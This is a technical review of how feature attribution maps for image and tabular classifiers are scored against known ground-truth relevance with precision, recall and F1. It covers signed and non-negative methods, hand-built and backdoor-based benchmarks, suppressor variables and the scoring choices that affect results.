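# Scoring feature attributions against known relevance: precision, recall, F1 and the missing negative values

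## Feature attributions, their signs and the three scores

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model. An attribution method takes a model, one input and one output, and gives each feature of the input a number, its attribution, for how much that feature contributed to the output. For an image classifier the features are usually pixels; for a model that takes patient records as input they might be symptoms. The attributions for one input form an attribution map. Developers use these maps to check, for instance, whether a classifier recognises cows by the animal or by the grass under it, and the check only works if the map accurately shows which features the model uses. Researchers sometimes know these features beforehand, and can then use precision, recall and F1 to measure how well the map matches them.

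In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) fed a photograph of a dog and a cat to VGG-16, a convolutional neural network that sorts photographs into classes, including "boxer" (the dog breed) and "tiger cat". The network gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40. An attribution map for "boxer" shows which pixels produced that score and how much each added to it or subtracted from it. The map for "tiger cat" should be different. But guided backpropagation, which sends a filtered gradient back to the pixels, produced nearly the same picture for both classes, while Grad-CAM highlighted the dog for "boxer" and the cat for "tiger cat".

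Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the task formally in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into several outputs, one per class. The user picks a target output $y_c$, and the attribution method returns the contribution of each $x_i$ to $y_c$. Heatmaps usually show positive contributions in red and negative ones in blue.

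This is a question about the model, and a map can answer it perfectly without showing anything about cats. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that many users and many developers of the methods instead assume that a strongly attributed feature is informative for the task, so that a highlighted object should be more frequent in one class than in another. It disputes this and argues that the salience of a feature drives the maps.

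### How the methods arrive at their numbers

The method that requires the least computation uses the gradient, which measures how fast the target output changes when one pixel changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced saliency maps based on this gradient. As Ancona and colleagues point out, these maps use the gradient's absolute value, so evidence for and against the class looks the same. Gradients also miss features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ receives zero attribution even though the output depends only on $x$.

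Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a reference input $x'$ that stands for "feature absent", often a black image. It adds up the gradients on the straight line from the reference to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the one-feature example, with 0 as the reference, this gives $x$ an attribution of 1, the whole output. In general, the attributions sum to the output for the input minus the output for the reference.

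Other methods change the input and measure how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position, a technique now known as occlusion. If the output falls, the covered patch was supporting the class; if it rises, the patch was counting against it. The result depends strongly on the size of the square. In a comparison by Ancona and colleagues, the main subject stood out only with the larger squares.

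*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) dims many random combinations of regions. A pixel's attribution is the average class score over the masked images that keep the pixel. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

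**Grad-CAM** works on the inside of a convolutional network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids (14 by 14 cells in VGG) that keep the layout of the image, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages over the $Z$ cells, which gives that map one weight for the class. It then adds up the weighted maps cell by cell and applies a ReLU:

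$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In a network with two feature maps, whose weights for "tiger cat" are 0.5 and −0.4, a cell where the maps have the values 2 and 1 gets 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. A cell with the values 2 and 3 gets 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

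Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the regions that support the class. They reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the image, and they found that the maps located objects less well without the ReLU. Because this rationale concerns locating objects, *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) treats the ReLU as an optional visualisation heuristic, and omitting it yields a signed Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues also recover some counter-evidence by flipping the sign of the gradients and computing a second map. But standard Grad-CAM returns no negative values, which will affect its scores.

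**Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and the others sit at their reference values. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

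The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the chance that exactly those features come before $i$ if all features are added in random order. So the Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0). Here $v$ is 0 for the empty set and for each single feature, and 1 for both together. Whichever feature is added first contributes 0, and the other then contributes 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½. The same averaging can give negative values. Suppose the output is 0 with neither feature, 4 with the first alone, 0 with the second alone and 3 with both. The first feature adds 4 or 3 depending on the order, an average of 3.5, and the second adds −1 or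 0, an average of −0.5. The two values must sum to the output with both features, which is 3.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of features. Sarpong and Commey call this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, and a small image has thousands. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed two approximations that appear in most comparisons. KernelSHAP queries the model with random subsets of features and fits a linear model much as LIME does, but with weights that would reproduce the exact Shapley values if it tried all the subsets. DeepSHAP is faster but works only on neural networks. It passes contributions backwards layer by layer using the rules of DeepLIFT, an older method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The result is exact for linear models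 and a heuristic for complicated architectures.

Grad-CAM and Shapley values are closely related, although their formulas look different. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, treats the cells of the convolutional grid as the players and replaces the network above them with a linear approximation. If the chosen layer sits directly before the network's global average pooling, the weighted sum inside Grad-CAM's ReLU at each cell equals that cell's Shapley value. Much of the practical difference between the two methods comes from the approximation, the coarse grid and the ReLU.

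Two well-regarded signed methods can disagree even on a simple function. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values give each feature ½ because removing either one brings the output down to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. The answer also depends on the reference. For $x_1 x_2$, changing the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) gives all the credit to $x_2$.

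### What a negative value means

A negative attribution means that the feature, compared with its absence, lowered the chosen output. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where the patient's sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. The negative sign doesn't mean "no fatigue" is a faulty feature, and its sign would be positive for the output "not flu". Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and the Shapley family are signed methods, meaning they can return both positive and negative attributions. Grad-CAM, absolute gradients and RISE (which averages probabilities) are non-negative methods.

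In most classifiers the classes also compete. The network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

A hypothetical classifier has only the two classes from the photograph example. The cat's pixels give "tiger cat" a logit of 2, the dog's pixels give "boxer" a logit of 1, and neither animal affects the other's logit. The probability of "tiger cat" is 0.73. Greying out the dog lowers the "boxer" logit to 0 and raises the probability of "tiger cat" to 0.88. The dog's pixels therefore have an attribution of 0 for the "tiger cat" logit and about −0.15 for the "tiger cat" probability, and both values are correct.

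In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) use this effect to build test cases with negative relevance, meaning evidence that lowers the output. Their classifier predicts the most common foreground colour in an image, and each logit is the number of pixels of one colour. After the softmax, every pixel of a competing colour lowers the target colour's probability.

Grad-CAM starts from the logit, before the softmax. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, but the map for a single logit can look quite different. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) removes this ambiguity with maps that explain why the model favours one class over a specific competitor. Computing the attribution from the softmax output has a similar effect, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*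 (2025) reports that this simple change also worked with vision transformers and other CAM methods. Anyone who scores signs therefore has to choose the target first (logit, probability or difference between two classes) and use the same one for the map and the ground truth. Otherwise a method can lose points even when its map is correct for the target it explains.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose we know that a model used exactly 100 of an image's 1,000 pixels to classify it. An attribution map marks 80 pixels as relevant, and 60 of them are among those 100. The map therefore has 60 true positives, 20 false positives (marked but not used) and 40 misses (used but not marked).

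- Precision is the share of marked features that are truly relevant: 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of truly relevant features that the map marks: 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67.

Low precision means the map marks features the model didn't use. A developer who trusts it will spend time fixing features that never mattered. Low recall means the map omits features the model did use. This is probably the worse fault for anyone looking for shortcuts, since an unmarked background looks like proof that the model didn't use the background.

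It is easy to raise either precision or recall by letting the other fall. A map that marks all 1,000 pixels has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.10, which is the prevalence, the share of features that are relevant. A map that marks a single correct pixel has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.01. F1 is low for both maps, at 0.18 and 0.02 respectively. But a middling F1 does not show whether precision or recall is low, so all three scores should be reported together.

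These definitions require each feature to be marked as relevant or not, but attribution methods return amounts. An evaluator can apply a threshold to the attribution map or, as Zhang and colleagues do, compute soft versions of the scores directly from the amounts. The counts also ignore direction unless the evaluator scores positive and negative relevance separately. A pixel that the map marks as supporting the class is otherwise a true positive even if it was evidence against the class.

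The scores also depend on how "relevant" is defined. In the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example, if a feature is relevant when removing it changes the output, both features are relevant and Integrated Gradients has a recall of only ½. Only $x_1$ is relevant if the definition instead requires that a small change to the feature changes the output, and the Shapley values then have a precision of ½. Neither method made a mistake, so a sensible test uses only models for which every reasonable definition gives the same relevant features.

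### Why ordinary models have no answer key

There is no list of the pixels that a network like VGG-16 actually uses. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts the right labels, but it doesn't record which features the network relies on. High accuracy doesn't show which features a model uses either, because many different models can reach the same accuracy with different information (statisticians call this the Rashomon effect). Zhang and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which the intended solution included objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. An evaluator who assumed that it used all the intended features would have given a correct attribution map a lower score for leaving out the centre.

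The obvious substitute is human judgement. Someone draws a box around the cat, and the score is how much of the map falls inside. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this measures how well a map matches what people would mark. If a classifier calls a picture a car partly because of the road, a map that includes the road is right but scores lower for it. Selvaraju and colleagues found a real case. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which hardly anyone would have marked by hand as relevant. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the map had correctly shown what the network was using.

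The reverse error is harder to notice, because a crisp outline of a cat looks like an explanation to people whether or not the network used the outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared several methods with an edge detector, which doesn't use the model or its training data. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to some of the attribution maps, and its outlines often fell on the parts of the image a person would expect to matter. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which also changed very little when the researchers randomised the network's weights.

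Researchers also can't rely on agreement between methods to show which attributions are correct, because the methods agree too little. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Another common test is to remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the network's score falls, but it may fall only because the altered images are unlike any the network saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of such unnatural images from those of a faulty model or attribution method. To tell these apart, researchers have to know what the model uses before they compute any attributions, so they have to design the data, the model or both.

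## Obtaining ground-truth relevance

An evaluator can obtain ground-truth relevance by planting informative features in the training data, setting a network's weights by hand, or removing parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes. Each method relies on assumptions about the model and requires the evaluator to decide what "relevant" means.

### Planting features in the training data

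The simplest procedure is to create a dataset in which only certain features carry information about the label, train a network on it, and count those features as relevant. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) built images this way in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (XAI stands for explainable AI). Each image is the sum of a fixed pattern multiplied by the class label (+1 or −1), a second pattern whose strength varies randomly, independently of the class, and noise. The pixels of the first pattern are the ground truth, because no other pixels are related to the label.

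This assumes that a network with accurate predictions uses all the planted features and nothing else. A network trained by Zhang and colleagues shows how the assumption can fail. Its training set had only two images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge, and the other showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. After training, the researchers split each image into two test images, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified 100% of the edge images correctly but only 50% of the centre images, which is chance. A map that showed exactly what the network used would have had a recall below one half when scored against both rectangles, because the network ignored the larger one.

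Two training images are an extreme case. Either object was enough to tell them apart, so the network didn't need to use both. Training on a larger dataset in which the objects vary independently would make the network less likely to ignore one of them, and an evaluator can run the same split-image test on any trained network. But the test only shows which objects the network uses, not which parts of them. A network that recognises squares might use the entire square, its sides or only its corners, and a ground truth that includes every pixel of the square would be wrong in two of these cases.

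Planted backdoors are a stricter variant. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network then classifies ordinary images normally but outputs the target class whenever the trigger appears. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) install such a backdoor and have each attribution method explain the target class for an image with the trigger. They then calculate what share of the trigger's pixels is among the most strongly attributed ones. If they select as many top pixels as the trigger has, this share is both the recall and the precision. For example, if the top 100 pixels include 70 from a 100-pixel trigger, both are 0.70.

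This method improves on ordinary planting because the evaluator has every image with and without the trigger. The two versions differ only in the trigger, and adding it changed the prediction to the target class in up to 100% of cases, so the trigger must have caused the change. Yang and colleagues criticise an earlier backdoor benchmark for not guaranteeing this. Their watermark also overlaps with different content in different images, which makes it harder for the network to rely on the watermark combined with its surroundings.

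This ground truth still has two gaps. The network may use only some of the trigger's pixels, and the original object, which is still in the picture, may well count as evidence against the target class. A signed method would then be right to give the object negative values, but a ground truth that contains only the trigger doesn't include them.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues build their networks by hand instead of training them, so they don't have to work out what the networks have learned. Their main model classifies images by their most common foreground colour. Each image has a dark grey background and four patches (triangles, squares or circles), each with its own colour. Every pixel inside a patch has a 50% chance of being background, so an attribution map that fills in a whole patch marks many irrelevant pixels.

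The network first has to recognise colours, which a computer stores as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Its building block is a function that is 0 for whole numbers up to $i$ and 1 for all larger ones:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

Subtracting two neighbouring functions of this kind gives a detector for a single number, $I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$. For $N = 5$, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three such detectors make a colour detector:

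$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

This is 1 if all three numbers match the colour $(R, G, B)$. If only two match, it is 2 − 2 = 0.

The next layers count the detected pixels of each colour. In a 6 by 6 image, a 3 by 3 filter whose weights are all 1 moves in steps of three pixels and produces four partial counts. A 2 by 2 filter adds these up. Trained networks don't have such uniform weights, so Zhang and colleagues also built a counter with partly random weights, choosing the remaining weights so that every pixel still adds exactly 1 to the total. The last layers pass the counts unchanged as logits to a softmax, which turns them into probabilities.

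For the predicted colour, the ground truth is +1 for every pixel of that colour, −1 for every pixel of a competing colour and 0 for the background. The negative values again come from the softmax. In a small image with four red pixels, three green ones and one blue one, the probability of "red" is 0.71. Deleting a red pixel lowers it by 0.24, deleting a green pixel raises it by 0.14, and deleting the blue pixel raises it by only 0.02. The directions of these changes agree with the signs in the ground truth, but their sizes don't match it because the designers gave every coloured pixel a magnitude of 1.

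The designers can also add channels that respond to any colour outside the list and feed into the counter through random connections. Unfamiliar colours then produce erratic outputs, much as unfamiliar images can in a trained network. Even pure black is unfamiliar, because the background is dark grey.

In this model, pixels of the same colour don't interact; each just adds to the count. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev, 2023) describes a network in which features combine through logical rules. Its smallest unit is a pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one colour channel. A "concept" consists of four neighbouring positions for such patterns, and each image has a 3 by 3 grid of places where concepts can appear. One concept is present if the upper two positions both have the right pattern, or if the lower two do. Each class is defined by where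 a concept appears in the grid. One class requires it in two particular places, another in exactly one of those two, and another requires it to be missing from four places.

Each logical operation is a single neuron whose output stays between 0 and 1. To find the ground truth, Brandt and colleagues start at the class score and pass its influence back towards the pixels, with one rule per operation:

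| Operation | Input weights | Bias | Influence passed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 and 1 | −1 | All of it to each input |
| OR | 1 and 1 | 0 | Divided among the active inputs |
| NOT | −1 | 1 | All of it to the input |

With these weights, each neuron computes the logical function it is named after. The AND neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both inputs are active and 0 when only one is. The OR neuron outputs 1 in both cases because its output cannot exceed 1, and the NOT neuron turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

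Suppose an image belongs to the class that requires the example concept at two positions. The class score has an influence of 1, and the AND passes 1 to each of the two concepts. If a concept has both its upper and its lower pair of patterns, the OR gives each pair ½. The AND inside each pair then passes ½ to each of its two patterns. If only the upper pair is present, its two patterns get 1 each.

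Brandt and colleagues calculate each pixel's relevance by multiplying the pattern's influence by the detector's weight for that pixel and by the pixel's brightness. In one row of every pattern, the brightnesses are ½, 1 and ½ and the weights are 1, 0 and −1. If the pattern's influence is 1, the three pixels have relevances of ½, 0 and −½. The brightest pixel in the row is therefore irrelevant, and the third has negative relevance even though the pattern as a whole supports the class. The designers added these complications to make the network more like a trained one.

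### Removing parts of the input

Hand-built networks have an exact answer key, but people want explanations of trained ones. For these, an evaluator can remove one part of the input at a time:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j)$$

Here $f$ is the output to explain and $g_j$ is the relevance of part $j$. The relevance is positive if removing the part lowers the output and negative if removing it raises the output. These values are doubtful for ordinary photographs, because photographs with a part removed are unlike the training images.

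Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, solve this problem by rendering their own images of birds and training on 50,000 of them, some with parts missing. Their 50 species are combinations of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. They can render the same scene without the beak, with the background visible where the beak was. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so the training target gives equal probability to every species that has all of the remaining parts.

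This procedure doesn't require guessing which features the network learned, but it assumes that each part acts on its own. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements describe a simplified model that processes the parts separately, and that the real network may not work this way. The dataset could lead the network to combine parts, because only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations are species, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. If the tail and wings identify a species, and the tail and beak do too, removing only the wings or only the beak may change very little. Hesse and colleagues therefore have a separate test that lists every sufficient set of parts and compares a map with the set it matches best.

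Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, apply the formula to silhouettes, time series and tables. A number in a table can't be removed the way a beak can, so they lower it by one small step. This measures how sensitive the output is to a slight change, not whether the feature's presence matters.

### The same model can have several ground truths

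Knowing every weight of a model doesn't settle what its true relevances are. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ OR $x_2$, where each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and both are present. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so single removal gives relevances of (0, 0), even though removing both lowers the output to 0. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. In each order, the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so the relevances are (½, ½).

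Now let the output be $x_1$ AND $x_2$. Removing either feature changes the output from 1 to 0, so single removal gives attributions of (1, 1), which sum to 2 even though the output is 1. The Shapley values are (½, ½), as they were for the product $x_1 x_2$.

| Model, both features present | Single removal | Shapley values | Brandt and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
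| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |

A ground truth can therefore favour the attribution method that shares its definition of relevance. If single removal defines the ground truth for the OR model, neither feature is relevant, but exact Shapley values mark both, so their precision is 0. If Shapley values define the ground truth, both features are relevant, but occlusion with one feature at a time finds neither, so its recall is 0. In both cases, the attributions are correct by the method's own definition. A benchmark like FunnyBirds gives an advantage to methods that remove parts and measure the change, and a benchmark built on Shapley values would give one to Shapley-based methods.

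Rescaling removes the disagreement only for AND. Zhang and colleagues and Brandt and colleagues both rescale each map by its largest value before scoring it, which turns (½, ½) into (1, 1), but no rescaling can turn (0, 0) into (½, ½).

Shapley values don't provide a unique standard either. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several versions that differ in how they use the model and the training data, and these versions can give different attributions for the same prediction.

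The definitions agree on the colour counter as long as the evaluator explains the logit. Each red pixel adds 1 to the red count however many others there are, so single removal and Shapley values both give it 1. The definitions disagree on Brandt and colleagues' network. After rescaling, Shapley values match its rules for both two-feature models, but single removal does not match them for OR.

### When a missing feature is the evidence

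One class in Brandt and colleagues' network requires a concept to be missing from four positions. When the network recognises this class, part of its evidence is the concept's absence, so the removal formula has no part to remove at those positions.

The simplest such model is $f(x) = 1 - x$ with the input $x = 0$, where the output is 1 because $x$ is 0. If the reference input is also 0, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give $x$ an attribution of 0, since the feature already has its reference value. If the reference is 1, both give it +1. Similarly, in the flu example, "no fatigue" can count against flu only if the reference is a patient who might have been tired. If the reference is a patient without any symptoms, "no fatigue" gets an attribution of 0 even if the model depends heavily on it.

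Images have the same problem when black stands for "absent", because a dark pixel has no brightness to remove. When a concept counts against a class, Brandt and colleagues replace brightness in their formula with 1 minus brightness, so that dark pixels get the largest amounts of relevance. They concede that their ground truth may differ from what an attribution method is designed to highlight. The sign is also debatable, because the gap supports the class while the concept that would fill it counts against the class.

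If a concept can appear in more than one form, it isn't clear which missing pixels should count as relevant to its absence. Brandt and colleagues built five versions of their network, one per concept, and because of this ambiguity they left the classes that depend on absence out of the tests for three of them. Their evidence on missing features therefore comes from only two concepts.

### Truth about the model or truth about the data

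So far relevance has meant a contribution to the model's output, but many users of attribution maps want to know which features are related to the thing the model predicts. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responded to. A biologist who trains a model on gene data usually wants to use it to learn about the disease. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues hold that attributions should reflect the model, even where it relies on correlations it shouldn't use. An attribution method without access to the model, such as *ExplainerPFN* (2026), can only aim to reflect relationships in the data.

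The two kinds of truth differ most clearly for suppressor variables, which are features that have no relation to the label themselves but help a model cancel noise in other features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model has to predict a signal $s$ from two features, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $d$ is an unrelated disturbance. On its own, $x_2$ carries no information about $s$. But $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the best model gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of $x_1$.

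Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Leaving out random noise, the blood glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 points to diabetes if the patient ate no carbohydrate, since 85 + 40 = 125. If the patient ate 100 units, the breakfast accounts for the extra 40 and the reading points to a healthy patient. For a given reading, a good model therefore lowers the probability of diabetes when the breakfast was large, and the Shapley value of a large breakfast is negative. This value describes the model correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

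Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that suppressors should not count as relevant, at least for most purposes. In their view, a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label, because people act on attributions as if this were so. A regulator might see a high attribution for sex in a hiring model and conclude that the model discriminates, when the model may be subtracting the influence of sex from another feature. Many popular methods can give suppressors non-zero values, including gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically how this happens for several methods when features are correlated. Tests that remove features don't detect this problem, because predictions do get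 worse without the suppressor.

If the question is about the model, that last fact is the best reason to count suppressors as relevant. *Feature salience* describes a model that uses a watermark's pixels only to subtract the watermark from the picture. "Correcting" such a model would be unnecessary and could make it less accurate. But a developer can start investigating what the watermark does only if the map shows that the model uses it. Haufe and colleagues themselves note that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a list of all the features the model uses.

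Much of the disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. In the example with $s$ and $d$, a change in the real disturbance raises or lowers $x_1$ and $x_2$ together. The model's output stays the same because the model uses $x_2$, which measures the disturbance, to cancel the disturbance's effect on $x_1$. An attribution method usually changes $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed, so the output changes by the full amount.

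Association with the label is also too narrow as a general definition of relevance, as Martin and Haufe concede. Suppose the label is 1 if two fair coins land differently and 0 if they land the same. Neither coin alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it. Both coins would therefore be irrelevant under any definition that considers one feature at a time. Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that uses a causal diagram and assigns the breakfast a relevance of zero. This requires knowing how the data were generated, which the designers of artificial data do but most users of attribution methods don't.

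When scoring explanations of a model's output, suppressors should count as relevant, since the output depends on them. Whoever writes the answer key has to state whether they count, because this choice can change the scores a lot. A map that marks both $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a precision of 1 if the key describes the model and ½ if it describes the data. Wilming and colleagues use a key that describes the data for their images, so a method can lose precision by correctly showing the pixels that the classifier uses to cancel the random pattern.

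### The price of a known answer

All these designs rely on simplicity to make the ground truth certain. Zhang and colleagues admit that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones and that they tested neither transformers nor data other than images. The networks aren't tiny, though. One that counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30 has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as the small trained network they compare it with. Brandt and colleagues kept their model simple so that people can check its ground truth directly, without a second benchmark to validate the first.

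FunnyBirds uses trained networks, but its birds are cartoonish. Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured body parts, and report that their measurements hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions. This is reassuring about backgrounds, but it is weak evidence about natural objects that have no clearly separable parts. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well.

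The designers mainly answer the criticism that their models are unrealistic by arguing that a simple model can still expose a bad method. Most attribution methods are supposed to work on any network of a certain type. Zhang and colleagues point out that failure on one such network is enough to refute this claim, while success on one doesn't show that the method works on the others. If a method can't find the relevant pixels for a network that only counts colours, there is little reason to trust it on a network that nobody understands.

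The reply is sound as long as the hand-built network is of the type the method was made for, which is questionable for the colour detector. Its response has a sharp peak at exactly one value, and the pixels that matter sit at that peak, where the gradient isn't well defined. This rarely happens with inputs to trained networks. A gradient-based method could therefore fail on this network for a reason that hardly ever arises elsewhere, so failure across several differently built networks is much stronger evidence against a method than failure on one.

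## Computing precision, recall and F1 from attribution values

An evaluator uses the ground truth to compute precision, recall and F1 for each attribution map. The evaluator usually chooses the output to explain, brings the map and the ground truth to the same resolution, merges the colour channels, rescales the values, decides between a threshold and soft scores, scores each input, and then averages the scores. Each choice can change the result even when the model and the attribution method stay the same.

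Soft scores show these effects most directly because they use the attribution amounts themselves. Let $a_j$ be the attribution of feature $j$ and $g_j$ its ground-truth relevance, which is 1, −1 or 0. Zhang and colleagues define

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

and compute F1 from the two as usual. Soft precision is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant features. Soft recall is the average attribution amount of the relevant features, so if the map's values lie between −1 and 1, it reaches 1 only when every relevant feature has an amount of 1.

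### From the model's output to one value per pixel

In the colour counter's small image with four red, three green and one blue pixel, only the red pixels affect the logit for "red", but all eight affect its probability. A perfect map of the logit has four non-zero values. If we ignore signs and score this map against a ground truth for the probability, its precision is 1 but its recall is only 0.5. Zhang and colleagues scored occlusion, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients against a ground truth for the probability, but they used occlusion to explain the logit and the other two to explain the probability. This puts occlusion at a disadvantage whenever the score includes negative relevance.

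The evaluator also has to decide which class to explain when the model is wrong. In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) trained three networks on artificial images of cells and explained the predicted class. A user would see that class, but the ground truth for a misclassified image marks the features of the true class. An online overview by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, relays the advice to score only inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently. This keeps the model's mistakes out of the attribution method's score, but it doesn't test the method on wrong or uncertain outputs, which are often the ones developers most want explained.

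Resolution matters mainly for Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid must be enlarged to the size of the image. This is usually done by interpolation, which blurs the edges. Suppose two neighbouring cells have the values 0 and 1, and each covers two pixels in a row. Interpolation gives the four pixels the values 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. If only the last two pixels are relevant, precision and recall are both 0.875, whereas copying each cell's value to its pixels would make both 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's lower precision to this blur. In the test of positive relevance, they compared Grad-CAM with a smoothed ground truth, which is fairer to it but makes its score harder to compare with the scores of methods tested against a sharp ground truth.

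An evaluator who resizes the input must resize the ground truth in the same way. Brandt and colleagues doubled the width and height of their images by placing each pixel at a random position in a 2×2 block, and put its relevance at the same position.

Many methods return three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and evaluators can merge them in several ways. Suppose a pixel's values are 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1. Their sum is 0, so the pixel looks irrelevant. The value furthest from zero is −0.7, so the pixel looks like counter-evidence. If the evaluator drops the negative value before adding, the result is 0.7 and the pixel looks like support. Tjoa and Guan use the sum, and Brandt and colleagues use the value furthest from zero.

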